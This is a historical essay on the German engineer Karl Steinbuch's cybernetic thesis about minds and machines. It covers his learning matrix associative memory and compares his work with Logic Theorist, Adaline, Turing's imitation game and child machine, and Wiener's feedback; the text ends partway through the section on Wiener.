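# Karl Steinbuch on Thinking Machines, Compared with Turing, Wiener and Early American AI

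## What did Steinbuch claim about minds and machines?

Karl Steinbuch (1917–2005) was a West German communications engineer who held that everything a mind does is information processing, and that engineers could therefore, in principle, build machines that do it too. Around 1960 he designed an early learning machine, the learning matrix. Better-known people were working on much the same questions. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named cybernetics in 1948, and the British mathematician Alan Turing wrote about thinking machines in 1950. The researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 began the American programme of artificial intelligence.

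Steinbuch was a baker's son from Cannstatt, near Stuttgart. He took his doctorate in physics in 1944 while on leave from the front, according to Klaus Biener's birthday tribute in RZ-Mitteilungen's *Geschichte der Rechentechnik* (1997). From 1948 to 1958 he worked at the Stuttgart firm Standard Elektrik Lorenz (SEL), where he became head of development and oversaw the ER 56, an early computer that used transistors instead of vacuum tubes. In 1957 he published the article "Informatik: Automatische Informationsverarbeitung" (automatic information processing). Biener credits him and his colleague Helmut Gröttrup with coining "Informatik", now the German word for computer science. Steinbuch held a chair at the Technische Hochschule in Karlsruhe from 1958 to 1980. The historian Philipp Aumann writes in *Kybernetik als technisch bedingte Wissenschaft und als wissensbasierte Technologie* (2007)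 that Steinbuch did less and less research himself and put his energy into lectures, broadcasts and popular books. The most important of these was the bestseller *Automat und Mensch* ("Automaton and Man").

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines under one theory. Aumann describes it as a programme for studying how a system functions, regardless of what it consists of, though he adds that there are almost as many opinions about its character as publications on it. Around 1960, the methods for making machines do mental work included artificial neural networks and symbolic AI. An artificial neural network consists of simple connected units and learns by changing the strength of the connections. Steinbuch's learning matrix is one example. Symbolic AI represents knowledge as symbols and solves problems by applying explicit rules and searching among possibilities.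 It runs on a universal computer, which can carry out any computation it has a program for, within the limits of its memory. A universal computer can also simulate a neural network, which is one reason special learning hardware later lost its appeal.

### The argument of *Automat und Mensch*

Steinbuch starts from what we observe of mental functions, which he describes as the "intake, processing, storage and output of information", in the words Aumann quotes from the book. Anyone can watch a pupil hear a question and answer it, but an observer has to infer the storage and processing. The list also leaves out what it is like for the pupil to hear the question. Steinbuch's description is therefore partly evidence and partly a decision about what to count as a mental function, and much of the later argument depends on that decision.

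In *Logische Verknüpfungen und Zuordner* (1961), a chapter from the first edition, Steinbuch wrote that organisms constantly combine signals from different sources into new ones, and that we become aware of very few of these combinations. For example, we combine signals unconsciously when we see a face in a pattern of black and white, and consciously when somebody calls us over from across the street and we go or wait depending on the traffic light. He thus treated perception and deliberate choice as the same type of operation, which is only sometimes conscious.

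Steinbuch then shifts the burden of proof. It seems neither proven nor even probable, he writes, that an explanation of mental functions must assume anything beyond physics. He has no experiment behind this and hardly needs one, because he is claiming only that the other side has not made its case, which does not make his own. He presents his positive claim as a belief that we can analyse thinking as rationally as we analyse metabolism or the play of our muscles. The comparison suggests an induction from physiology, which had explained a lot of the body through physics and chemistry alone. That is a respectable reason to expect the same of thought, but it does not establish it.

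From this Steinbuch derived what he called the thesis of cybernetics, that the processes of life and of the mind "can in principle be completely explained" by the arrangement and physical interaction of the organism's parts. Because he claims only that a complete explanation is possible in principle, he does not have to supply it, but he does rule out any part of life or mind that physics could not explain.

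Steinbuch adds that every subjective experience corresponds to a physically describable state of the organism. Aumann reads this as a rejection of psychophysical parallelism, the doctrine that mental and physical events run side by side without acting on each other. But parallelists also believe that each experience has a physical counterpart. The thesis of cybernetics does conflict with parallelism, because it holds that the physical side explains the mental one. In the passages Aumann quotes, Steinbuch gives no evidence for the correspondence, and it is hard to see what evidence an engineer could have offered, since a machine that sorts letters correctly does not show whether experiences have physical counterparts.

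Steinbuch's evidence was that devices had begun to perform functions that, until shortly before, people had regarded as a monopoly of organisms, especially human beings. The examples were real but modest. His 1961 chapter on character recognition, *Zeichenerkennung*, lists among its sources a 1960 report by W. Dietrich on a reader for typewritten digits. In the same chapter, Steinbuch writes that in no other field are artificial systems so obviously inferior to organic ones as in vision. He contrasts this view with that of a famous nineteenth-century physicist, who supposedly said he would dismiss any optician who delivered an instrument as imperfect as the human eye.

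Steinbuch also says that building a technical system as large and complex as the human nervous system, which nobody had yet done, is a question of technical effort and not a problem of principle. In a lecture at Karlsruhe in June 1959, which Aumann summarises, he had already named memory capacity as the brain's greatest advantage over the computer, and called the advantage temporary because computer memories were growing so fast. His forecast about storage was well founded, but it does not establish the conclusion he wanted, because a memory of the right size may still have the wrong organisation, and nobody in 1959 knew the right one. To conclude that a sufficiently large machine would be a mind, one has to assume that only the number, arrangement and interaction of the parts matter. That assumption is itself the thesis of cybernetics, which the machines were supposed to support.

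Steinbuch also jumped from some mental functions to all of them. In Aumann's reconstruction, he reasoned that if engineers can reproduce individual mental functions, then all the functions together reproduce the mind as a whole, the mind is fully explicable, and a human being is nothing other than an especially complex information-processing machine. Steinbuch called this picture cybernetic anthropology. Aumann finds it paradoxical that the picture grew out of the laboratory work at Karlsruhe rather than guiding it. Steinbuch reached his philosophy of mind by generalising from machines he already had.

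He did not, however, think that the brain is a computer. In a passage Aumann cites from page 258 of the book, he says that the two have very little in common, and that their substance, structure and essential functional properties do not agree to any notable degree. The "only agreement" is that both do things that one can call mental. He also denied that his view belittled human beings, saying that nature had given the brain a capacity, reliability and efficiency that the engineer could not attain and could only admire. This seems to conflict with the statement that building a system as complex as the brain is merely a question of effort. The two are compatible if "could not attain" describes the engineering of the day and "in principle" describes what physics allows, but Steinbuch does not make that distinction in the sentences Aumann reports.

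### Four editions and the problem of dates

Steinbuch reworked *Automat und Mensch* for ten years, and the subtitles record a change of emphasis.

| Edition | Subtitle | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | *Über menschliche und maschinelle Intelligenz* (On human and machine intelligence) | 253 pages, 20 chapters |
| 1963 | *Kybernetische Tatsachen und Hypothesen* (Cybernetic facts and hypotheses) | 392 pages, 20 chapters |
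| 1965 | The same as in 1963 | Revised and enlarged again |
| 1971 | *Auf dem Weg zu einer kybernetischen Anthropologie* (On the way to a cybernetic anthropology) | 266 pages, 18 chapters |

The first edition of Steinbuch's *Automat und Mensch* (1961) discussed human and machine intelligence side by side. The second (1963) was more than 50% longer and had a subtitle that distinguished facts from hypotheses, which he kept for the third (1965). For the fourth (1971), he revised the text again, shortened it for a paperback, and gave it a subtitle about human beings.

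Much of the technical material remained in the fourth edition (1971), including the first edition's chapters on logical combination and character recognition, both somewhat shortened. The longest chapter, at 28 pages, covers conditioned reflexes, the learning matrix and other adaptive structures, although by about 1970 Steinbuch's institute had stopped trying to build the matrix as hardware. He opened the edition with a chapter called "Kybernetische Anthropologie" and included one on consciousness. Another chapter, on a "hypothetical cognitive system", has almost the same title as his paper in the proceedings of the 1967 Alpbach university weeks (edited by Moser, 1968), so it probably grew out of that paper.

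The edition matters for dating Steinbuch's claims. Aumann cites the book by its 1961 title and adds the fourth edition in brackets, without specifying which one his page numbers refer to. The observation about mental functions, the thesis of cybernetics and the remark about effort come from pages 2 to 8, which exist in every edition. The comparison of brain and computer on page 258 cannot come from the first edition, *Automat und Mensch* (1961), which ends at page 253 and whose main text ends before the bibliography on pages 231 to 247. In the fourth edition, page 258 is the last page before the bibliography, and pages 2 to 8 fall within the chapter on cybernetic anthropology, where one would expect such statements.

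Aumann most likely quoted the 1971 text throughout, but this is not certain. The second edition is also long enough to have a page 258, and in the fourth edition that page ends a chapter on the press, an odd place to compare brains with computers unless Steinbuch was concluding the whole book. It is therefore safest to treat the exact wording of the thesis of cybernetics as his position by 1971, perhaps earlier. His general outlook is certainly older. In the 1961 chapters, he already described seeing and deciding as the combination of signals, and in the June 1959 lecture he already treated the brain's lead in memory as temporary.

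### Taube's charge of circularity

Mortimer Taube, an American writer on information retrieval, attacked this way of thinking in a book that appeared in German in 1966 as *Der Mythos der Denkmaschine* ("The Myth of the Thinking Machine"). He objected that work claiming to demonstrate the likeness of man and machine is circular, because researchers "discover" what they have already postulated. Taube was criticizing cybernetic thinking and supposedly intelligent machines in general, and Aumann applies his objection to Steinbuch.

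One way of using the learning matrix to argue about the brain is circular. Suppose an engineer builds a circuit modeled on the brain as he imagines it. When the circuit does something that brains do, he concludes that the brain works like the circuit. But he built in the resemblance from the start, so he cannot claim to have discovered it. Aumann thinks Steinbuch argued this way, and adds that Steinbuch had not studied physiology in any depth. If Aumann is right, the matrix was based on an engineer's guess about the brain, and its success could not confirm that guess.

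Steinbuch's appeal to machines also supports a more careful inference that is not circular. If someone claims that a task such as reading digits requires a mind that physics cannot explain, an engineer can refute the claim by building a digit reader from purely physical parts. The refutation holds whatever else the device and the brain do or do not have in common, because it requires only that they perform alike. Steinbuch claimed exactly this much when he said that computers and brains share only their performance. This qualification therefore protects him from Taube's criticism better than his use of the matrix does, but the argument does not show him how the brain performs the task.

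A critic could still reply that the device does not really read, since for a person reading includes understanding the sign. Steinbuch's answer has to rely on his opening description of mental functions as the intake, processing, storage and output of information. Under that description the device does read, but otherwise it performs only the part of reading that an observer can measure. Taube has a point here, and a better machine would not have answered it, because the disagreement is about what a machine would have to do to count as reading. Even for someone who accepts Steinbuch's description, the refutation covers only one function at a time. Steinbuch was extrapolating to the functions that no machine had yet performed, which in 1961 included most of human vision.

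### The reassessment of 1971

By the time the fourth edition appeared, progress had fallen short of the extrapolation. In "Maschinelle Intelligenz und Zeichenerkennung" ("Machine Intelligence and Character Recognition"), a 1971 article in *Die Naturwissenschaften* that Aumann quotes at length, Steinbuch admitted that the field had been unable to meet the expectations of the 1950s. He also saw "a certain resignation" among researchers as the size of the task became clearer. He explained the principle of the learning matrix again and still considered it fundamental to machine intelligence. But by Aumann's account, he now claimed only that his invention was one of the earliest developments based on the functional similarity between organic and technical information processing.

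Steinbuch did not give up his thesis. He wrote that there was no reason to suppose that machine intelligence would suddenly meet an insurmountable difficulty, such as a function that cybernetics could not explain. He was now using the old argument about the burden of proof to defend a research programme that had disappointed its supporters. The argument has a weakness that was easier to overlook in 1961. If building a mind is only a question of effort, every failure can be blamed on too little effort, and it becomes difficult to say what result would count against the claim. Steinbuch does name one, a function beyond cybernetic explanation, but a decade of slow progress looks the same whether or not such a function exists.

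Steinbuch had come to expect that programs on sufficiently large universal computers, rather than special circuits, would solve difficult recognition problems such as diagnosing X-ray images. He thought that until such computers existed, research on problem-solving by machine would be of only theoretical interest. Through simulation, it could reveal the informational structures behind human thought and behaviour. It could also prepare people for the day when computers would be "possibly 'more intelligent'" than they were.

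## How did his learning machines work, and how did they differ from early American AI?

In a June 1959 lecture at Karlsruhe, published in 1960 as "Lernende Automaten" ("Learning Automata"), Steinbuch argued that the main difficulty in developing automata was writing their programs. This had become routine for numerical work, but for other tasks people did not even have working hypotheses. His examples were finding new mathematical laws by manipulating logical relations, and putting words together into meaningful, grammatical text for automatic translation. Where nobody could write the program, a learning machine should "find the necessary program steps itself" (quoted in Aumann).

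Steinbuch defined a learning automaton as one that changes its behaviour on the basis of its experience. In the procedure he described, the machine first tries out several possible actions in an internal model of the outside world, then carries out only the one for which the model predicts the desired reaction. A machine steering a vehicle, for example, would work out where each turn of the wheel leads and make only the turn that keeps the vehicle on the road. Steinbuch admitted that the computers of 1959 had too little memory to model a complicated world, so learning automata would be useful only "where relatively simple models suffice". Translation, one of his own examples, was therefore not yet feasible.

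In the early 1990s Steinbuch gave a more personal motive, telling Hecht-Nielsen that watching his own children learn had given him an intense desire to understand the mechanisms of learning and thinking, according to the obituary *1917 Karl Steinbuch 2005* (Widrow, Hartenstein and Hecht-Nielsen, 2005).

### The learning matrix

Steinbuch first tried to build such learning into a circuit with the learning matrix, which he presented in 1961 in the new journal *Kybernetik*. He based its design on the conditioned reflex. A dog that repeatedly hears a bell just before its food arrives will eventually salivate at the bell alone. In the matrix, a set of features takes the place of the bell and a meaning takes the place of the food. Others also drew on Pavlov. *Pawlow und sein Hund* ("Pavlov and His Dog"; Kohler, 1961) took up the subject in the same volume of the journal. In the United States, *Conditioned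 Cybernetic Machine* (Cautela and Mikaelian, 1963) cited an earlier machine that learned to respond to a whistle paired with a light.

The matrix is a grid of wires. The wires in one direction carry features, such as whether a particular spot on a sheet of paper is dark. The wires in the other direction stand for meanings, such as the letters of the alphabet. Every feature wire crosses every meaning wire, and the crossing points are the memory. In the learning phase, an operator presents a set of features together with its meaning, and connections form at the crossings. Steinbuch called the use phase, when the machine can do what it has learned, the *Kannphase* ("can phase"). In this phase, the operator can put in features and get a meaning, or put in a meaning and get its features.

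Suppose a matrix has four feature wires and has learned three meanings, A, B and C. A 1 means that a feature is present and a 0 that it is absent. The matrix scores each meaning by counting the positions at which its stored pattern matches the input.

| Stored pattern | Agreement with input 1101 | Agreement with input 0100 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 1100 | 3 | 3 |
| B = 0110 | 1 | 3 |
| C = 0011 | 1 | 1 |

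The input 1101 differs from A only by a stray signal on the fourth wire, so the matrix still returns A. If the operator then activates the wire for A, the matrix returns 1100, the original pattern without the error. The input 0100 differs from both A and B in one position, so the matrix cannot select one over the other.

Actual learning matrices could use more information than this. *Learning Matrices and Their Applications* (Steinbuch and Piske, 1963) describes a binary matrix in which the strength of a connection depends on how often the feature and the meaning have occurred together. The matrix then selects the meaning by maximum likelihood, choosing the one that would make the observed features most probable. Suppose that feature 1 was present in nine out of ten examples of A and feature 3 in six out of ten examples of B, while the other features never varied. Then A would produce the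 input 0100 with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.4, so the matrix would break the tie by choosing B.

Steinbuch and Piske also describe a nonbinary matrix, whose connections hold graded values such as brightness. Both types tolerate irregular errors in the input, within limits. The nonbinary matrix also tolerates some systematic distortions of the whole set of values. It was harder to build because each crossing point had to hold a quantity rather than a yes or no.

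In modern terms, the learning matrix is an associative memory, which retrieves an item from part of its content or from something paired with it. In *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction* (2026), Lansner, Knoblauch and colleagues call it the earliest work of this kind in electronics and computer science. In *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024), McAlister, Robins and Szymanski explain that recall from meaning to features is perfect because each item has its own row, so no item can interfere with another. They add that, for the same reason, similar items can never merge into a single typical one.

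That seems to contradict Steinbuch and his assistant Helmar Frank, who in 1961 used the matrix as a model of perception because they thought it recognises types of similar signals and so reduces the amount of incoming information. But McAlister and colleagues assume a separate row for every item. If an operator instead gives a hundred different handwritten A's the same meaning, the frequencies in that row add up to a typical A. The matrix can therefore form a type, but only if somebody has already decided which examples belong to it.

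This also limits what Steinbuch could claim about meaning. Claude Shannon's information theory left out the meaning of messages, and Steinbuch thought his matrix could model it. In the matrix, however, a meaning is a wire that a person has labeled. The circuit shows how a machine might link signs to meanings that people supply, which is useful for reading letters, but it does not explain how signs come to have meaning.

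Steinbuch hoped to use the matrix to recognise characters and speech, decode distorted signals and retrieve information. A demonstration model from 1969 uses photocells to scan the five vowels in upper and lower case, and a matrix of two hundred relays to learn and recognise them, according to *Lernmatrix*, a page by ZKM, the Karlsruhe museum that shows the model. The model can also recognise letters that differ somewhat from the ones it has learned. Two hundred relays would be enough for ten letter shapes with twenty feature wires each.

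### From recognising to acting

The basic matrix did not solve the problem of the 1959 lecture. It can return only stored meanings, but a translator has to produce new sentences. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^30 ten-word sequences, far too many to give each its own wire. The matrix also lacks the internal model in which a learning automaton was supposed to test its actions.

Steinbuch tried to close this gap by connecting two or more matrices. He called the result an autonomous learning-matrix dipole and said that it adapts to a given outside world according to a predetermined scale of values. *Der autonome Lernmatrix-Dipol* (Steinbuch and Lipp, 1965) presented it in a volume on teaching machines. Aumann explains that connecting matrices let engineers build in internal models that could themselves adapt. Matrices suit this purpose because they can recall in two directions, condensing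 many incoming signals into one meaning and expanding one meaning into many outgoing signals. Steinbuch saw the same pattern in people, who compress what their senses take in and expand a decision into many movements.

The dipole could learn which actions worked, but the engineer still had to supply the scale of values that defined success. Even so, Steinbuch wrote in 1962 that automata could improve by "mutation and selective breeding" of their programs and would arrive at ways of functioning that their designer had never thought of. This requires a source of new variants and a test to select the good ones. A single matrix has neither, because it only records the pairs an operator presents.

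### Matching and searching

In their 1955 funding proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth meeting, the Americans John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester conjectured that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence, including learning, so precisely that "a machine can be made to simulate it" (quoted in Seising 2023, *Geschichten der Künstlichen Intelligenz in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland*). Given his thesis of cybernetics, Steinbuch had little reason to dispute that this was possible in principle, but his lecture was about tasks that nobody could yet describe precisely enough to program. For these, he proposed to describe only how a machine learns and to let it acquire the task from experience.

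The Dartmouth conjecture is compatible with that approach, and the proposal listed neuron nets among its topics. In 1956 Rochester and his colleagues simulated a network of 69 artificial neurons to see whether the neurons would form groups that keep each other active. No such groups formed, as Lansner and colleagues recount. Frank Rosenblatt published his perceptron, a network that learns to classify patterns, in 1958, and Bernard Widrow was building learning networks at Stanford. Steinbuch's work therefore contrasts with symbolic AI rather than with American research as a whole.

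The best early example of symbolic AI is Logic Theorist, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed with the programmer John Clifford Shaw and presented at Dartmouth. It proves theorems of formal logic by working backwards. To prove B, it looks for a known theorem of the form "if A, then B" and then tries to prove A. It repeats this step until it reaches a statement that is already established. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica* this way. *Principia Mathematica*, by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell, was the standard work on logic.

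| | Learning matrix | Logic Theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A set of features, or a meaning | A formula to prove |
| What it stores | Connections between features and meanings | Axioms, rules and theorems it has already proved |
| How it reaches an answer | It compares the input with all stored meanings and selects the best match | It tries one step after another until it arrives at a known theorem |
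| Where it fails | Several meanings match equally well, or nobody has stored the right one | The possible steps multiply until time or memory runs out |

Logic Theorist could construct a proof that nobody had given it, which the learning matrix could not do. But it needed its problem stated in exact symbols and could not recognize a smudged letter. The two approaches were good at different things, so the existence of one did not count against the other.

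Logic Theorist also casts some doubt on Steinbuch's account of the problem. In 1959 he said that people lacked even working hypotheses for finding mathematical laws by machine, but the program had already been proving theorems for about three years. His statement is defensible only if taken narrowly, since Newell and Simon gave the program theorems to prove and did not ask it to discover interesting new ones. Still, searching by rules was certainly a working hypothesis, and it concerned the manipulation of logical relations, which Steinbuch had specifically mentioned.

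Minsky's "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence" (1961) shows that the two sides nevertheless had much in common. According to Seising, Minsky wanted computers that could search, recognise patterns, learn, plan, and build models of their environment by induction. Steinbuch's learning automaton, which tests possible actions in an internal model, needs nearly all of these abilities. His learning matrix provides pattern recognition and one kind of learning.

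Minsky also discussed the credit-assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which moves deserve the credit when a machine wins a game after forty moves. The learning matrix avoids this problem because its operator supplies the correct meaning with every example. A machine that has to find its own program steps does face it, because a good final result does not show which steps produced it. This problem was a large part of what still separated the matrix from the machine of the 1959 lecture.

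### The comparison with Adaline

Adaline (short for "adaptive linear"), which Widrow and his student Ted Hoff introduced in 1960, was much closer to the learning matrix than Logic Theorist was. In a demonstration version, the operator set a pattern on a four-by-four array of switches and used another switch to set the desired output to +1 or −1. Adaline multiplied each input by an adjustable weight and added up the results. It then compared the sum with the desired output and changed the weights to reduce the error.

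Widrow heard of the learning matrix soon after its publication and invited Steinbuch to Stanford in 1964 to compare designs. Widrow and colleagues call Steinbuch's approach "radically different". The visit led to a joint 1965 paper, "A Critical Comparison of Two Kinds of Adaptive Classification Networks", whose title puts the German and American machines in the same category.

The main difference is that the binary matrix changes its connections according to how often features and meanings occur together, whether or not it would already have given the right answer, while Adaline changes its weights in response to its errors. If two photocells sit so close together that they always give the same signal, a matrix that treats every wire as separate evidence will count that signal twice, which can lead to a wrong decision. Adaline can correct for the duplication because the resulting error changes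 its weights.

Adaline generally needs repeated presentations of the examples before its weights settle, while a simple learning matrix can store a pattern in one presentation. The operator also cannot feed +1 into a trained Adaline and get a pattern back, because many patterns lead to the same output. Steinbuch's design was better suited to storing and retrieving items, and Widrow's to drawing a boundary between overlapping classes.

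### The dispute over the brain model

Critics objected much more strongly to the learning matrix as a model of the brain. In a 2006 interview with Aumann, the mathematician and computing pioneer Friedrich Bauer called it "utter humbug" and "crudely mechanistic", and said that Steinbuch's models of the brain had always been quite inadequate. The biologist Bernhard Hassenstein, whom Aumann interviewed in 2005, granted that it had brought "a new idea" into cybernetics but denied that it could model memory or intelligence. He complained that engineers had ignored how behavioural biologists define them.

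Hassenstein's objection is more useful because it suggests what to check. The matrix reproduces one aspect of conditioning, the link between things that occur together. In animals, the timing of the stimuli also matters, and the response fades if the bell keeps ringing without food. An engineer could add these effects to a circuit, but they don't follow from the principle of the matrix. McAlister and colleagues also judge the matrix biologically implausible, because something outside the network has to assign each item its own row.

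Two engineers had earlier judged the learning matrix more favourably. In 1977 the Viennese computer pioneer Heinz Zemanek admitted that it had not delivered "what we all expected of it at the time", but he still thought that the Karlsruhe school's work on character recognition and adaptive systems would have been inconceivable without it. Wolfgang Hilberg, an electrical engineer, wrote in 1995 that Steinbuch had created a technically usable system for processing analogue and digital data in parallel, on the model of biological systems. Both defended the matrix as engineering and as a stimulus to research, so Bauer and Hassenstein could agree with them and still reject it as an account of the brain.

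Frank had offered a better defence in 1961. He wrote that he and Steinbuch wanted to replace people in certain mental tasks by the simplest technical means, not to imitate organisms as exactly as possible, and that the matrix performed "merely the same task" as a human mind. On this view, the biologists' objections do not apply. But Frank added that some basic features of the processing, and perhaps even of the circuitry, might be similar in the matrix and the nervous system. He also recommended the matrix as a model for problems in psychology, and the objections do apply to that use. According to Aumann, physiologists hardly used the matrix.

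### Why the hardware disappeared

Biologists' doubts had little to do with the learning matrix's failure in industry. Steinbuch had begun the work at SEL and continued it in Karlsruhe as the firm's paid adviser. In August 1960 he described the matrix to an SEL director as "a magic wand for learning processes", but admitted that he could hardly point to an immediate application. He asked SEL to invest based on what he called a sure feeling. A year later he proposed that the firm take over the whole project and set up a small research laboratory without deadlines.

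SEL's management had meanwhile decided to restrict long-term development projects like this one. In November 1961 it told Steinbuch that it could no longer promise effective support and that he was free to look for another industrial partner. The firm wanted returns sooner than he could deliver, and he had given it no product to sell. It had not found a technical flaw in the principle. SEL continued to help with his patents, including the one he received for the matrix in 1965, but no other company took up the development.

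Accounts differ on how much the matrix was used. Lansner and colleagues write that several devices were built "and even used in applications", citing Steinbuch and Piske. Aumann, who worked from Steinbuch's correspondence with SEL, finds no application that would have justified mass production. They could both be right if there were a few working devices. The birthday tribute in RZ-Mitteilungen credits the matrix with making automatic translation and modern fax machines possible, which is hard to believe of a circuit that never reached mass production.

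During the 1960s the West German defence ministry paid for much of the institute's work on recognition and adaptive systems, and from 1966 the researchers concentrated on aerial photographs. They built special equipment to scan the pictures and reduce the information, then used an ordinary computer for the evaluation. In 1968 and 1969 the institute developed an adaptive industrial controller, a device that learns to keep a system stable. The researchers modelled its learning process on the learning matrix, but implemented both the trainer and the trainable classifier as programs on a digital computer.

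By about 1970 they had given up building the matrix because it had proved unsuitable for practical use. They could try a different learning rule on a universal computer by changing the program, but a hardware matrix would have needed new components or wiring.

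## What did he share with Turing and Wiener, and where did he part from them?

Steinbuch's institute turned from special circuits to programs on universal computers, an approach Turing had recommended in 1950. This does not show that Steinbuch got the idea from Turing, because people working on the same problem often arrive at the same idea independently. Knowing what he had read would help settle whether Turing influenced him.

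### What Steinbuch read

The nine references in Steinbuch's 1961 chapter on character recognition include an article on human visual perception by the German physiologist Erich von Holst and *Vision and the Eye* (1948) by M. H. Pirenne. He also cites "Pattern Recognition and Learning" (1956) by Oliver Selfridge, an American who had studied under Wiener and taken part in the Dartmouth meeting. Steinbuch therefore read English and followed at least some American research. He also knew a little more physiology than Aumann's criticism suggests, though two references don't show that he knew the subject well.

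His paper on the learning matrix, published the same year, drew on Pavlov and Shannon. According to Aumann, Steinbuch thought the computer age urgently needed a theory of meaning to supplement Shannon's information theory, because computers were generating new meanings.

It is harder to say what Steinbuch took directly from Wiener. His 1962 article "Kybernetik. Weg zu einer neuen Einheit der Wissenschaften" ("Cybernetics: Path to a New Unity of the Sciences") shows that he knew Wiener's programme, but he could have learned of it second-hand. The evidence shows only that he could have read several other authors, such as W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who built a device that restored its own stability after a disturbance.

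| Author | Evidence that Steinbuch used him | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Wiener | He adopted Wiener's term and programme, but it is unclear which books he had read | *The Human Use of Human Beings* in German from 1952, *Cybernetics* from 1963 |
| Turing | None found | The 1950 paper in German from 1967 |
| Ashby | None found | *An Introduction to Cybernetics* in German from 1974 |
| Rosenblatt | None found | Papers on the perceptron in English from 1958 |
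| Hermann Schmidt | None found | An article on control engineering in German from 1942 |

Steinbuch may have read them despite the lack of evidence. The nine references come from a single chapter, and the first edition of *Automat und Mensch* has a 17-page bibliography. Aumann writes that Steinbuch knew of related work in Russia, East Germany and the United States. Other German-speaking specialists certainly knew these authors. A survey of automata and thinking from around 1961 lists Turing's 1950 paper, Wiener, Ashby and Rosenblatt along with Steinbuch's own "Lernende Automaten".

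A decade earlier, Germans had much less contact with the field. Wiener, Ashby and the American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch all spoke at a conference on computing machines and human thought in Paris in January 1951. *Thinking about Machines and Thinking* (Brock, 2021) recounts that only one of the 259 listed participants came from Germany, the mathematician Alwin Walther. Walther took the abstracts home to Darmstadt, where he built a library that became an important resource for German computing. Steinbuch could have used it, but there is no evidence that he did.

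Steinbuch could also have drawn on a German tradition. Hermann Schmidt, a physicist who chaired the German engineers' committee on control engineering, had begun thinking along similar lines before Wiener named cybernetics. In 1942 he compared a hammer with an aircraft that steers and stabilises itself, as Hans-Christian von Herrmann recounts in *Einführung* (2025). A hammer drives in nails only if somebody supplies the force, skill and attention, whereas the aircraft fulfils its purpose by itself, so a person is no longer part of the means of achieving it.

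Schmidt's collected texts include an essay called "Kybernetik als anthropologisches Problem" ("Cybernetics as an Anthropological Problem"), a review of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* and a piece on Wiener's death. The essay's title resembles Steinbuch's cybernetic anthropology, but that is not enough to show that Schmidt was one of his sources. Schmidt came from control engineering and asked what happens to people when technology can fulfil its purposes without them, while Steinbuch came from telecommunications and wanted to explain the mind.

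### Turing's imitation game

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and tries to work out which of them is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would misidentify the woman as often if a machine took the man's place.

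Turing wanted a new question because people do not agree on what "machine" and "think" mean. If ordinary usage decided the matter, he wrote, one might as well take an opinion poll. The typed messages keep the machine's appearance and voice out of the test. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning.

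Steinbuch's description of mental functions also relies on what an observer can see. But he used it to argue for a complete physical explanation of the mind, which Turing did not do. When the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson objected that a machine would have to write a sonnet because of emotions it felt to count as thinking, Turing replied that by this standard nobody could be sure that anyone else thinks, and that we normally follow the polite convention that everyone does. He admitted that there was something mysterious about consciousness, but did not think we had to solve the mystery before answering his question.

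Turing's position is therefore easier to defend. A machine could win the imitation game even if Steinbuch's thesis of cybernetics were false. But its success would not show how a brain works, and the game does not provide the account of the mind that Steinbuch wanted.

Steinbuch and Turing also set different standards for a machine. By Steinbuch's standard, a device that reads typed digits already performs a mental function. The same device would fail Turing's imitation game, because the interrogator can ask about poetry, arithmetic or anything else. The test requires this breadth from the start, but an engineer in 1960 would get no credit under it for a useful partial success.

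### The child machine and the learning matrix

In 1950 Turing wrote that the main obstacle to building a thinking machine was programming, and that he expected engineers to provide enough memory. Steinbuch said nearly the same thing in 1959.

Turing estimated that about a billion binary digits of storage would be enough for the imitation game, and that he could write about 1,000 digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working for fifty years would produce 60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 digits, or about 1.1 billion, if they threw nothing away. He remarked that a faster method seemed desirable.

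Turing proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. A punishment signal would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward would make it more likely to. Since rewards and punishments carry little information, Turing also wanted to give the machine instructions in a symbolic language. He had taught one such child machine a few things himself, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

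A learning matrix gets much more help from its teacher than Turing's child machine does. To teach it the 26 letters, the operator presents an A and activates the wire for A. A child machine that guesses wrongly and receives only a punishment signal still has 25 letters to choose from. But rewards also work where the teacher can judge a result without knowing the right action, as in chess. Steinbuch's later dipole of connected matrices is closer to the child machine in this respect, because the engineer gives it a scale of values rather than the correct response to every situation.

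Turing wanted to run his child machine on a universal computer, which can imitate any machine that moves between a finite number of distinct states. Leaving speed aside, nobody then has to build a new machine for each task. But speed gave Steinbuch a sensible reason to build special circuits, even if universal computers later proved more practical. A hardware matrix can compare an input with all its stored meanings at once, while an ordinary computer has to do it step by step.

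The contrast is also less sharp than the 1950 paper suggests. In a 1948 report, Turing had described networks of simple connected units that a teacher could organise by training, and proposed to simulate them on a computer. The report did not appear in print until 1968, so it cannot have influenced the learning matrix, but it shows that Turing was interested in learning networks as well as programs. He differed from the early Steinbuch on how to build such networks.

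### Wiener's feedback

A machine uses feedback when the result of its action helps determine what it does next. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with the desired temperature and switches the heating on or off. During the Second World War, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns. It predicted where an aircraft would be, compared the prediction with the position it then observed, and used the error to improve its next prediction.

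In 1943 Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth generalised this idea in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology". They described both animals and machines by their input and output, regardless of what they were made of. In this description, a cat chasing a mouse and a machine moving towards a light both use feedback to direct their behaviour towards a goal. Von Herrmann points out that the three men were proposing a method of description and did not assume that animals and machines have the same nature.

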